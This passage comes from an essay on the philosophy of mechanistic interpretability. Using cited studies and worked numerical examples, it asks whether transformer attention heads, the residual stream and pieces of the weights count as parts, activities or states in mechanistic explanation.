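An entity engages in an activity because of its properties, as the charges on the sodium channel's corkscrew let it rotate. For attention, Kamath and colleagues look for the relevant properties in pairs of features. They use SAEs to approximate each stream as a sum of feature directions. If feature *a* has direction uₐ and strength fₐ at the position doing the reading, and feature *b* has direction u_b and strength g_b at the position being read, the pair contributes

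fₐ g_b (W_Q uₐ) · (W_K u_b)

to the score. Adding up all the pairs, along with terms for constants and for whatever the SAEs missed, gives the score exactly.

When Haiku continues "Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue", two kinds of pairs of query and key features contribute independently to attention. "Mary" matches "token after Mary", and "name of an aunt or uncle" matches itself. Mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", contribute weakly. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) likewise finds interpretable subspaces within a head's queries and keys, in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 3 4B.

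Explanations still need heads as well as pairs of features. The formula contains the head's own matrices, so the same pair can have opposite effects in different heads. Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow. In one group of heads, which they call concordance heads, the match between "yellow" and "banana" raised the score. In another group, the discordance heads, it lowered the score, and "red" with "banana" raised it. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed where they attended and flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also helped to check whether 18 + 5 = 23. The features explain why a head attends to "banana" on this occasion, but an explanation of the difference between the groups has to include the heads.

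Feature pairs can also explain attention that makes no sense at the level of words. Luger and colleagues found a head attending from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The text was about Zambia, and an earlier head had written Zambian features at that "a". The later head tends to connect places that don't belong together. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08. In 98% of 185 test sentences that listed five cities and claimed that all were in one country, the country's name attended more to the one foreign city than to any other.

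The pairs explain the scores, but not how each position's attention weight depends on the other positions' scores. If the second score in the three-position example rises from 0 to 2 while the first stays at 2, the first position's attention weight falls from 0.79 to 0.47. To explain why a head attends to one word, researchers also have to explain why it doesn't attend to the others.

### What happens when a head is missing

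Rushing and Nanda measured how far models compensate for a missing head. A head's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the score of the correct next token. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, something later in the model has made up the other 0.3. They call this self-repair and found it in several families of models on ordinary text. It was rarely complete and varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes it more than made up for the loss.

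Some self-repair happens without another part taking over. Removing a head's output usually makes the residual stream shorter, so normalization divides the stream by a smaller number and amplifies everything else in it. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this effect, which occurs even when no heads or MLPs come after the removed head.

The best-known case is a task in which GPT-2 small is given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and favours "Mary" as the next word. Three name-mover heads do much of the copying of the name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that ablating all three reduces the lead of "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the backups as well does nearly twice as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. Gong and colleagues also removed the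 name movers while holding the heads that their method had identified as backups at their original outputs. The lead then shrank sharply, so the compensation does come from changes in those outputs.

Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant until the name movers are gone. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that nothing switches on. Suppose one component adds 1 to the score of the right answer and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. The later component was already offsetting the first, and it responds to the missing signal by the same rule as before.

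Ahmad and colleagues tested the two accounts by turning a signal down gradually instead of deleting it. A backup that switches on should stay constant until the signal passes some threshold, whereas a counterweight should change in proportion to the signal. They ran the test on true-or-false questions in four models, measuring neurons and directions within heads and MLPs. Of the 81 neurons and directions downstream of the signal, 68 responded reliably, and straight lines fitted to the responses at three signal strengths predicted those at two others fairly well. In GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test showed the same straight-line pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

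That is good evidence against a switch in those seven heads, but not in every case of self-repair. In Pythia-410M, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed, one at a time, ten heads that retrieve earlier text. Heads that suppress copying gradually stopped suppressing it, as Ahmad and colleagues would expect, but the contribution of a separate set of backup heads also grew. Cutting only the direct connection from the retrieval heads to the backups didn't produce that growth, so the backups were responding to more than the loss of a direct input.

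"Backup" describes a head's role, not a kind of head. Rushing and Nanda note that researchers first took name movers and backup name movers for different kinds of component, but the backups also move names in other texts. They do so in the original task as well if they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read.

Whether a backup is a component of the mechanism depends on the phenomenon. A completely dormant head contributes nothing to the intact model's preference for "Mary", but it helps the model keep that preference after damage. A counterweight is a component of the intact mechanism because it reduces the preference, much as acetyl-CoA is a component of the mechanism it slows down. Ablating heads one at a time is a poor way to apply Craver's test here, because a name mover can look unimportant when backups compensate for its loss.

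### When several heads share an activity

In *self-repair*, the heads involved each still do something recognizable. An attention computation that no single head performs would be a more serious problem for the view that heads are parts. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, report such computations in a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. Training favours needing only a few pieces on any input, and requires that the others can be removed in any combination, even one chosen by an adversary, without much harm.

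A layer's query matrix stacks the query matrices of all its heads, so one piece can affect several heads. Most of the pieces in the attention layers affected more than one. Even attending to the previous token, the standard example of something a single head does, turned out to be distributed over several heads.

Luger and colleagues also suspect that models spread some attention behaviours over several heads, but say they have no confirmed example in a real large language model. They want to find a behaviour that makes little sense in any one head and becomes clear only when researchers look at a few heads together. The result from Bushnaq and colleagues doesn't establish whether larger models do this, and a piece that spans several heads could also reflect heads that do similar jobs in parallel.

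*HydraHead* (2026) defends heads as meaningful functional units, citing studies in which a few specialized heads contributed most to the models' performance and researchers could prune most of the others with little loss. This evidence supports treating those few heads as working parts, but it is less informative about the rest, which might be idle, redundant or useful only on texts that the studies didn't include.

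Mechanists can accept that several entities share an activity. When several people carry a piano, the carrying belongs to the group, but each person is still a separate entity. Similarly, if a few heads jointly attend to the previous token, the heads can still be parts, and the attending can be something they do together. But we can then no longer identify the activities by listing the heads and assigning one activity to each.

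Luger and colleagues hope for a better unit, an "attentional feature", which would look roughly like a head but do only one job. The line-width head would then divide into three such units, while the answer-selection head might be a single complicated one. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* already offers graphs of Qwen3-1.7B with learned nodes for attention, but those nodes belong to a replacement model, as dictionary features belong to an SAE. Luger and colleagues propose a more direct test but haven't done it. They would look for weights for three separate heads that each do one of the line-width head's jobs and together reproduce its output.

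## Where does the residual stream blur the line between parts and activities?

Attention heads and neurons influence each other only through the residual stream. A head adds a vector to the stream, and components in later layers respond to its contents. The stream makes it harder to say what is a part, what is an activity and what is a state, because it is a running sum with arbitrary coordinates and an addition stays in it long after the head has finished. This complicates the view, which has so far seemed reasonable, that the adding is something the head does and a direction is a property of the stream.

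### Two ways to reach (2, 1)

Suppose the stream at one position has only two numbers and starts at (0, 0). One head adds (1, 0) and another adds (1, 1), so the stream is now (2, 1). On a different prompt, the same heads add (2, 0) and (0, 1), which also makes (2, 1). Every later component that reads this position receives the same two numbers in both runs, so none of them can respond to the difference. Each head's contribution is part of the stream's history but can't be recovered from its current state.

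In a circuit diagram, an arrow from a head to a later neuron suggests that the neuron receives that head's output separately, but it receives only the sum of everything written to the residual stream so far.

But the same problem arises in nerve cells. Many synapses change the voltage across one cell's membrane, and a sodium channel responds to that voltage regardless of which synapses produced it. Physiologists can still find out what one synapse contributed by blocking it, and interpretability researchers can do the same with a head. If they remove the first head's addition, the stream falls to (1, 1) in the first run and to (0, 1) in the second. A later neuron with input weights (1, −1) would have received 1 in both runs, but now it receives 0 in the first and −1 in the second. So each head made a definite contribution, but researchers have to intervene on the head or save its output to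 learn what it was.

Components could also avoid the loss by writing to different subspaces of the stream. Elhage and colleagues note that a head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write to subspaces that don't overlap, and then we can tell from the stream alone which one wrote. The stream has too few dimensions for every component to do this. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that could have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one.

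### Turning the stream round

Unlike an MLP's hidden layer, the residual stream has no privileged basis, so an engineer can rotate it, along with the weights that read from and write to it, without changing what the model does. For example, a quarter turn takes any pair (a, b) to (−b, a), so a stream of (2, 1) becomes (−1, 2). A component with input weights (1, 1) received 2 + 1 = 3 before the turn. The same turn changes its weights to (−1, 1), so it still receives 1 + 2 = 3.

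Whether this rotation works for a whole model depends on the kind of normalization. Normalization that only divides the vector by its overall size and multiplies it by a single learned number gives the same result whichever way the axes point. Standard layer normalization also subtracts the average of the coordinates and scales each coordinate separately, so an engineer would have to absorb those steps into the neighbouring matrices before rotating.

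In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tried the rotation on a trained 200-million-parameter model with the simpler normalization. The model's loss was about 3.02 nats, and random rotations changed it by far less than retraining with a different seed would.

Yet Tim Dettmers had reported that a few coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any others. In a typical layer of a standard 200-million-parameter model, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found 20 to 60 such outliers among 1,280 coordinates. If the model had spread its information over random directions, no coordinate should have stood out. The three researchers ruled out normalization and rounding as the main causes and suspect Adam, the training algorithm, because it adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. Models they trained with rotations built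 in had no such outliers in the stream and worked just as well. The outliers therefore look like a side effect of training.

If no axis is special, a direction in the stream matters because some components write along it and others respond to it. In the example, the 3 stayed the same after the rotation, and it depends on both the stream and the input weights.

Even the angle between two additions is a fact about how the model works only because something in the model, here normalization, depends on it. Without normalization, the engineer could also slant the space, taking (a, b) to (a + b, b). The additions (1, 0) and (0, 1), which were at right angles, would become (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. The stream (2, 1) would become (3, 1), the input weights (1, 1) would become (1, 0), and the component would still receive 3. Normalization rules this out because it depends on the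 vector's length, which slanting changes.

The residual stream can still be a part even though it has no preferred axis, just as a billiard ball is an object without one. But the rotations do show that the stream's coordinates aren't separate parts, and they support treating directions as properties.

### A connection that nothing stores

If a neuron in layer 3 has output vector (2, 1) and a neuron in layer 20 has input weights (1, −1), their dot product is 2 − 1 = 1. Normalization aside, each unit of activation in the early neuron therefore adds 1 directly to the late neuron's input sum. Elhage and colleagues call this product a virtual weight. It works like a wire between the neurons, but the model stores only the two vectors, not their product.

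Machamer and colleagues require an activity behind every arrow. This arrow spans 17 layers, but it meets the requirement because the early neuron adds a vector, the stream holds the sum, and the late neuron takes a dot product with it. The virtual weight measures how well the early neuron's output matches the late neuron's input. It is a relation between the two neurons, like the match in shape and charge between a neurotransmitter and its receptor. That match explains why the two bind, but nobody would list it as a third entity or as the activity of binding.

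Two things can match without ever interacting, as when a toxin fits a receptor in an animal that never encounters it. The same happens in models, because so many vectors share the small space of the residual stream that some match by accident. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a note from Anthropic, examines a one-layer transformer without normalization, whose residual stream has 256 dimensions. Its 2.9 million parameters become about 331 million when written out as virtual weights.

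For example, the model can finish the capitalized word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN", but the largest virtual weight running directly from "IN" to the output favours "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so any effect this connection has makes the prediction worse. The effect is usually small because other contributions outweigh it. When the researchers ranked the connections from "IN" by their effect on the output instead of their size, "E" rose to second place.

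Deleting the least effective 70% of the virtual weights across the whole model raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and deleting 85% raised it by 0.1. A large virtual weight is therefore poor evidence for an arrow in a circuit diagram unless someone also measures its effect on real text. The diagram stays large even without the accidental matches, because by the note's rough estimate, the helpful connections still outnumber the original model's parameters. The choice of units may be part of the reason, since the note suggests that a better set would need fewer connections.

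In a model with normalization, the connection between an early neuron and a late one has no fixed strength, because everything else in the residual stream affects how much of the early neuron's addition reaches the late one.

### Adding, and having been added

Interpretability researchers often describe a component as writing a feature to the residual stream. The writing is an event, and what the component wrote then becomes part of the stream's state. The phrase "a feature write" covers both the event and its result, which makes it hard to say whether a write is an activity.

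In biology, "sodium influx" names an activity, and the raised sodium concentration afterwards is a state, which Machamer and colleagues call a termination condition. The two are easy to distinguish because the concentration can stay high when no sodium is entering the cell. Similarly, adding a vector is an activity of a head or a neuron, and containing that vector is a state of the stream. It is less obvious how long that state lasts and what can change it.

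What a component adds to the residual stream stays there until another component cancels it. Suppose a head adds (3, 0) to an empty stream, and a later neuron has input weights (1, 0) and output vector (−1, 0). The neuron's activation is 3, so it adds (−3, 0) and returns the stream to (0, 0). Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in real models, where some neurons have output vectors that point nearly opposite to their input weights, and some heads attend mostly to their own position and may remove what they read there. They suggested that these components free up space for others, and compared this to memory management in a computer.

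*An adversarial example for direct logit attribution* gives more concrete evidence from a four-layer transformer, where later components remove what earlier ones wrote. Direct logit attribution scores components by their direct effects, so it would give the head in the example a score of 3 and the neuron a score of −3, even though their writes cancel out. Layers between the head and the neuron may still have used the cancelled write. To check, researchers have to examine the stream before the neuron removes it.

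Normalization can weaken a write's effect on later blocks without changing the write itself. Each block rescales its own copy of the stream before reading it. Suppose, for simplicity, that it divides the copy by the copy's length. If the stream is (3, 0), the block receives (1, 0). If another component then adds (0, 4), the stream becomes (3, 4), which has length 5, so the next block receives (0.6, 0.8). The first write is still 3 in the stream, but the next block receives it as 0.6 instead of 1.

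So the influence of the first write has fallen by 40%, though nothing acted on it specifically. Activities still account for the whole change, since one component adds a vector and another divides the sum by its length. Similarly, adding water to a salt solution lowers the concentration without removing any salt, and a cell that responds to concentration will respond differently.

### Fluid, membrane or location?

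Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel, which suggests a comparison with the fluid between two nerve cells. One cell releases neurotransmitter molecules, which diffuse across the gap and bind to receptors on the other cell. Machamer and colleagues reproduce a textbook diagram of this process and list its entities, including the membrane, vesicles, molecules and ions, but they don't mention the fluid. The cells have to be close enough for diffusion, and Machamer and colleagues count such spatial arrangements as part of the mechanism's organization. If the stream is like the fluid, we could treat it as a medium and leave it off the list of entities too.

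But transmitter molecules stay separate in the fluid of a synapse, so one could in principle follow a single molecule from the cell that released it to the receptor where it binds. Nobody could follow the head's (1, 0) through the stream, because after the second addition the stream contains only (2, 1). The model has nothing that corresponds to the transmitter, only the stream and its changing values.

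The receiving cell's membrane is a better match for the residual stream. Many synapses act on the membrane, their effects combine into a single voltage, and other components respond to that voltage. On this comparison, the stream at each token position is an entity, its vector at a given moment is its state, and directions are its properties. The stream is a passive part in Bechtel and Abrahamsen's sense, like the blood in the heart. On an account where every part must do something, it would have to count as a medium rather than a part.

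Researchers also use the stream as a location, as when they patch "layer 12, position 10". Only the position is a place, since the layer is a stage in the history of the stream at that position. The organization also includes which components can read which additions, as the next section discusses.

The formula for a layer includes addition, which has no weights or unit of its own. Machamer and colleagues hold that there are no activities without entities, so what does the adding? In a chip, a circuit does. In the network as specified, the simplest answer is that heads and neurons act on the stream by adding to it, as the heart acts on blood by squeezing it, so the addition needs no separate entity.

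### Looking for parts in the weights

The stream changes throughout a run, while the weights stay the same. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) propose looking for a network's mechanisms in the weights, arguing that training put them there and activations are only the result. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, treats all the weights as one long vector and splits it into parameter components, which are vectors of the same dimension that must add up to the original. The network should need as few components as possible on any one input, and each should be simple, involving few layers and few directions.

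Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the network on some inputs and estimate how much each component affected the output.
2. Add up only the components with the largest effects, and run the network again with these as its weights.
3. Adjust the components so that the second output comes closer to the first, while keeping their sum right and each of them simple.

A matrix with only four numbers shows why the demand for few components matters. Let its rows be (1, 1) and (0, 1), so that it turns the input (1, 1) into (2, 1). Here are two ways to split it into pieces that each read along one direction and write along another:

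- In split A, one piece reads with (1, 0) and writes (1, 0), and the other reads with (0, 1) and writes (1, 1).
- In split B, one piece reads with (1, 1) and writes (1, 0), and the other reads with (0, 1) and writes (0, 1).

| Input | Output | What the pieces add in split A | What the pieces add in split B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | (2, 0) and (0, 1) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
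| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| (1, −1) | (0, −1) | (1, 0) and (−1, −1) | (0, −1) |

For the input (1, 1), the pieces produce the same two pairs of additions as the heads at the start of this section. The heads' additions came from different runs, and a researcher could tell them apart by saving each head's output. Here the matrix and the input are the same, and no saved activation would show which pair of additions took place. The choice between the splits has to depend on other inputs. If the data contain only (1, 0) and (0, 1), split A never needs more than one piece at a time, while split B sometimes needs two, so the method selects A.

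Braun and colleagues tested the method on small networks. They trained one with only 50 neurons to compute 100 functions, one for each input number. The method found components that each compute one function using several neurons, even when those neurons were spread over two layers. But it needed careful tuning, and some components also computed part of a second function. It also needs a lot of memory, because every component takes as much as the whole network.

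*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced the computation needed by splitting each matrix separately into pieces like those in the table. Small trained networks predict how far each piece could be turned down on a given input without changing the output. Training tests these predictions by turning pieces down at random within the predicted limits. It also penalizes every piece predicted to be needed.

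Even in the 50-neuron toy network, which was built for the purpose, the number of parts found in one matrix depended on the method. The older method split the matrix that carries the neurons' output back to the stream into about 100 components, roughly one for each function. The newer method found 50 pieces that all work together, which Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey count as one large component. They attribute the difference to a badly chosen setting in the older method, and they may be right, since the newer split reproduces the network's computations more cleanly. But they hadn't known in advance which answer to expect.

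### From toy networks to a language model

In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues applied a further version to the small language model in which they had found attention spread over several heads. It splits 24 matrices into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 of these do anything, and the model uses an average of 205 at each token position. This is the version that requires unneeded pieces to be removable in any combination. Without that rule, someone could invent a separate piece for every text in the training data that gives the right output for that text. These pieces would reproduce the model perfectly without revealing anything about how it works.

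The model only partly meets the requirement, because the supposedly unneeded pieces matter more than the split implies. When Bushnaq and colleagues searched for harmful combinations of these pieces, a 20-step search changed the model's predictions by 0.83 on a standard measure of the difference between probabilities, and a 320-step search changed them by 40. With only the needed pieces switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8 to 12% of its training.

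Some pieces behave like working parts. In a text where the model gave ">" a probability of 0.547 as the closing bracket, removing one piece lowered this to 0.158, removing another lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. The researchers also found a piece that responds to the first character of emoticons. When they replaced the direction it writes, the model began to complete emoticons with "o", for a surprised face. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did this with fewer side effects, even though they had picked the task because the model seemed to have suitable pieces for it.

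The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that such demonstrations stop at about 100 million parameters, 10 to 1,000 times fewer than in the Gemma 2 models with publicly available SAEs. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) saves computing power by looking only for the pieces a model uses on chosen data.

Pieces of the weights avoid some of the stream's difficulties. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes each piece by the direction it reads, when it is active and the direction it writes. Rotating the stream rotates both directions, but doesn't change the number of pieces or how strongly each one responds. A piece that spans two layers can also contain both ends of a virtual weight, so the connection is inside a part. And because the weights don't change during a run, a piece is easy to distinguish from what it does.

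Braun and colleagues nevertheless call their components "steps in the neural network's algorithm", and a step sounds like an activity. The method finds the components by looking for steps, since it groups weights according to when the network needs them, so the phrase means more than that each component performs one step. Bechtel and Abrahamsen valued a match between part and operation because researchers could identify each separately. Here the method partly builds in the match, so evidence for it has to come from tests that the training didn't include, such as the emoticon edit.

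The arrows are also incomplete. Bushnaq and colleagues can graph how strongly each piece influenced the others on a given text, but they point out that nobody could compute the model's output from this graph, because it leaves out what the nonlinearities do when several pieces act on the same neuron. Machamer and colleagues would count that as a gap in the explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues add in a footnote that one would first have to accept that such mechanisms exist at all in networks larger than toy models.

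### Same weights, different data

In the examples, these difficulties do not refute the division into entities and activities. They would if an item had to be both under a single description, or if something changed and no entity could be responsible. Once we choose heads and neurons as the units, they are the entities, adding is their activity, and the stream is what they add to. The same holds if we choose pieces of the weights instead.

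The answer depends on the choice of description, as it can in biology. Machamer and colleagues say that transcription, the copying of DNA into RNA, can count as an activity in a larger mechanism, although it has its own mechanism with many entities. Those two descriptions are compatible because one is just more detailed than the other. Splits A and B are equally detailed, but they disagree about what was added to make (2, 1). Biologists seldom face this kind of disagreement, because molecules are separate whether or not anyone describes them.

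The inputs do, however, give a reason to choose between splits A and B. Split A gives the shorter account if the inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If they are (1, 0) and (1, −1), split B never needs more than one piece and A sometimes needs two, so the same method would choose B even though the weights are the same. Philosophers already accept that a mechanism's parts depend on the phenomenon, and here the phenomenon has to include the inputs the network receives.

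## How is a transformer's computation organized?

A mechanism is more than a list of parts, whether those parts are heads and neurons or pieces of the weights. All the main accounts also require organization, meaning that the parts produce the phenomenon because of how they are arranged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts mechanisms with aggregates, whose properties are sums of the properties of their parts. This contrast is harder to apply to transformers, because every head and neuron acts by adding a vector to a running sum.

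### Four tests for an aggregate

Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, gives four conditions that a property must meet to be aggregative:

1. *Intersubstitution.* The property stays the same when someone rearranges the parts or swaps them for equivalent ones.
2. *Size scaling.* Adding or removing parts changes only the amount of the property.
3. *Decomposition and reaggregation.* The property stays the same when someone takes the system apart and recombines the parts in other groupings.
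4. *Linearity.* The parts neither help nor hinder one another in producing the property.

The mass of a pile of rocks meets all four, but the pile's stability does not, because moving one rock can bring the rest down. A system can therefore be an aggregate with respect to one property and organized with respect to another.

Wimsatt also uses the example of amplifiers connected in series. If they multiply a signal by 2, 3 and 5, the total gain is 30 in any order, so an aggregative property needn't be a sum. But the order can matter if the amplifiers are connected differently. Suppose the first two work in parallel and the third amplifies the sum of their outputs. The total gain is then (2 + 3) × 5 = 25, and swapping the 2 and the 5 changes it to (5 + 3) × 2 = 16. Wimsatt thinks researchers often find conditions under which a property looks aggregative and later forget those conditions.

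### Adding up the final scores

The score that a transformer gives to a token comes close to being aggregative. The final stream is the original token vector x₀ plus everything that the heads and MLPs added, c₁ to cₙ. Normalization divides this sum by a number *s*, which depends on its size, and the model then takes the dot product with a vector u for the token in question. Leaving out constants,

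score = u · (x₀ + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / s

If we hold *s* at the value it had in that run, each component contributes a term, u · cᵢ / s, to the score. Suppose the terms for "Austin" are 4, 2 and −1. They add up to 5 in any order, and the sum stays the same if we first combine the 4 and the 2 into a total for their layer. A further term of 1 would raise the score to 6.

In the real model, *s* depends on all the additions together, so removing one component rescales the contributions of the rest. This is one source of self-repair. Wimsatt compares errors like treating *s* as fixed to approximating a curve by a straight line near one point and concluding that the curve is straight.

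At least in small models, researchers can make *s* constant with little effect on how well the model predicts text. In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) replaced the varying part of normalization with a constant in small trained models, then trained them a little further. The two-layer models then had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 117.2, compared with 117.5 before the change.

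The sum also treats each component's output as fixed, although what a head in layer 20 adds depends on what earlier layers added. Direct contributions are therefore aggregative only after the components have finished affecting one another's outputs.

### How a model continues "A B … A"

The induction circuit shows that one attention head can depend on another's output, which such a sum leaves out. If a text contains "A B" and later another "A", many models predict "B", even when the tokens are random. An induction head does this by attending from the second A to B and copying it. But an attention score depends only on the streams at two positions, and B's token vector contains no information about A, so another head must first add that information to the stream at B's position.

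Elhage and colleagues worked out how this happens in a two-layer model without MLPs. For the text "A B C A", the steps are:

1. In layer 1, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies the token it finds into a separate subspace of the stream. B's position now carries a mark that means "the previous token was A".
2. In layer 2, the induction head at the second A computes its query from the current token, A.
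3. It computes its keys from the marks, so the only key that matches is the one at B's position.
4. The head copies the current token from that position, which raises the score of B.

With made-up scores of 4 for a match and 0 otherwise, the induction head's attention from the last position is:

| Position | Token | Mark after layer 1 | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.017 |
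| 2 | B | A | 4 | 0.948 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.017 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.017 |

Swapping the two heads without changing their matrices puts the induction head in layer 1 and the previous-token head in layer 2. The induction head now runs before the previous-token head has written any marks. All four scores are 0, so it spreads its attention evenly and copies a mixture of half A, a quarter B and a quarter C. The previous-token head then writes marks that no later head reads. Each head still follows the same rule, but the model can't continue the sequence. Putting both heads in the same layer also fails, because both would read the stream before either had written to it.

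The circuit therefore fails Wimsatt's first condition. It also fails the second, because removing the only previous-token head eliminates induction rather than reducing it.

The order also holds in trained models. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, gave transformers lists of random vectors. One vector in each list was correlated with a query, and the model had to find that vector and copy the one after it. In models with 2 to 32 layers, success coincided with strong previous-token and induction heads, and the previous-token heads were always in an earlier layer than the induction heads.

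Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested the explanation by changing the architecture. They let each head mix the key at each position with the key at the position before:

new kⱼ = g kⱼ + (1 − g) kⱼ₋₁

Training sets *g*, between 0 and 1, for each head. When *g* is close to 0, the key at B's position is computed from A, so a single head can perform induction by itself. One-layer models with this change improve at using earlier text to predict later text, while ordinary one-layer models barely do. Induction therefore requires a key that depends on the preceding token, and an earlier head is only one way to provide it.

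The evidence from larger models is mixed. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed eight or nine previous-token heads from each of three open models and measured how often they correctly continued artificial repeated sequences. In Pythia 1B, accuracy fell from 4.05% to zero, but was 4.40% when a matched random set of heads was removed instead. The two-step account predicts this, although the model was already poor at the task. In OLMoE, removing the previous-token heads reduced accuracy from 4.8% to 0.3%, but removing random heads also reduced it to 1.3%, so the result is weaker evidence about previous-token heads in particular.

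### Queries, keys and values

One head can influence a later one in three ways, which Elhage and colleagues call K-, Q- and V-composition. In K-composition, the earlier head's output affects the later head's keys, as in the induction circuit. In Q-composition it affects the queries, and in V-composition it affects the values.

Catruna and Radoi found Q-composition and K-composition working together in masked diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. An ordinary induction head can compute its query from the current token, but in these models that token is hidden. Instead, one early head copies in the token to the left, and another copies in the token to the right. Later induction heads attend to a position with the same neighbour and copy its token. The same early head thus supplies both the query at the hidden position and the key at the position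 that holds the answer.

In V-composition, a later head passes on what an earlier one copied. Suppose two previous-token heads are in successive layers and the text is "A B C". The first head copies A to B's position, and the second copies that A from B's position to C's. Information has moved two positions, although each head attends only one position back. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head because it has its own output matrix and its own attention pattern, the product of the two heads' patterns.

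A transformer can have far more potential virtual heads than heads. Mistral-7B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of 32 layers, which could form about 508,000 pairs from different layers. Elhage and colleagues tested whether such pairs mattered in their two-layer model. They froze all the attention patterns and reran the model with saved head outputs to remove only the paths through two heads. This hardly changed the loss. They suspect that virtual heads matter more in larger models.

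A circuit diagram needs to show which kind of composition each arrow stands for, because the same plain arrow between two heads can stand for computations that give different predictions. Suppose the later head in the "A B C A" example still attended to B's position but took its values from the marks. It would copy the mark there, which is A, so the model would predict A instead of B.

### What takes the place of space and time?

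In biology, much of a mechanism's organization is spatial and temporal. A transformer's specification contains no speeds or durations. Its heads don't have locations in the way ion channels do, because each head runs at every token position with the same weights.

Token position is the closest thing a transformer has to spatial arrangement. A neurotransmitter molecule has to diffuse across a gap, but an attention head can read from one token back or ten thousand in a single step. Position affects the result only through the mask and through heads whose attention scores depend on it. As *What Survives the Reset* (2026) describes the induction circuit, the previous-token head attends purely by position, and no part of the circuit depends on what the tokens mean.

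The causal mask limits which positions can be connected by preventing each position from reading later ones. Catruna and Radoi compared diffusion models, which have no such mask, with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. They measured how much a repeated passage raised the log-probability of the right token. In two-layer diffusion models, the gain was 4.13 nats when the other copy came earlier and 4.07 when it came later. (A gain of 4.13 nats multiplies a probability by about 62.) An ordinary model can't copy from later text. But the diffusion models weren't better at induction in general. When the nearby text was visible only on the left, they gained 2.23 nats, compared with 3.46 for ordinary models. The two kinds of model also had different training objectives, so the comparison doesn't isolate the mask's effect.

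Layer order takes the place of temporal order. In a single run, a layer can affect only higher layers, and in a model with a causal mask, a position can affect only itself and later positions. For example, a result from layer 20 can affect layer 21 at a later position, but not layer 5 at any position. A single run therefore has no feedback like that of acetyl-CoA, which slows its own production.

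When a transformer generates text, each token it produces enters the first layer at the next position. This creates a loop that lets layer 20 affect layer 5 at a later position, but only by affecting which token the model produces. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits, while the residual stream contains hundreds or thousands of numbers at each position.

Most software that runs transformers also stores each head's keys and values, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. This works because the causal mask prevents later tokens from changing anything at earlier positions. The stored vectors are a form of memory, but they don't add a second loop. Each layer reads only its own stored keys and values, and the software could recompute all of them from the text.

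Temporal organization in a transformer is a matter of which steps depend on which others. When a step happens on the chip matters much less. When a model processes a prompt, the chip can finish layer 1 at every position before it starts layer 2. When the model generates text, the chip runs every layer for one token before it starts layer 1 for the next. Feeding the finished text back in as a prompt changes the order of many of the steps, but the numbers are the same apart from rounding.

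### The indirect-object circuit

The name movers that help GPT-2 small to complete "Mary and John … John gave a drink to" with "Mary" belong to a larger circuit, which Wang and colleagues published in 2023. It was an influential early attempt to explain a complete behaviour of a trained language model, and it combined several kinds of head:

1. Duplicate-token heads, at the second "John", detect that this name has occurred before. Previous-token and induction heads provide similar information by another route.
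2. S-inhibition heads ("S" is for "subject") carry this information to the last position, where it changes the queries of the name movers.
3. Name movers attend to the name that isn't repeated, "Mary", and copy it.

The circuit also contains the backup name movers, along with negative name movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to.

The order matters here, as it does in induction, because a name mover in a layer before the S-inhibition heads would have no information about which name to avoid. A list of the heads' direct contributions to the output can mislead. S-inhibition heads matter mainly because they change where the name movers attend, and their own additions to the score of "Mary" don't measure that effect.

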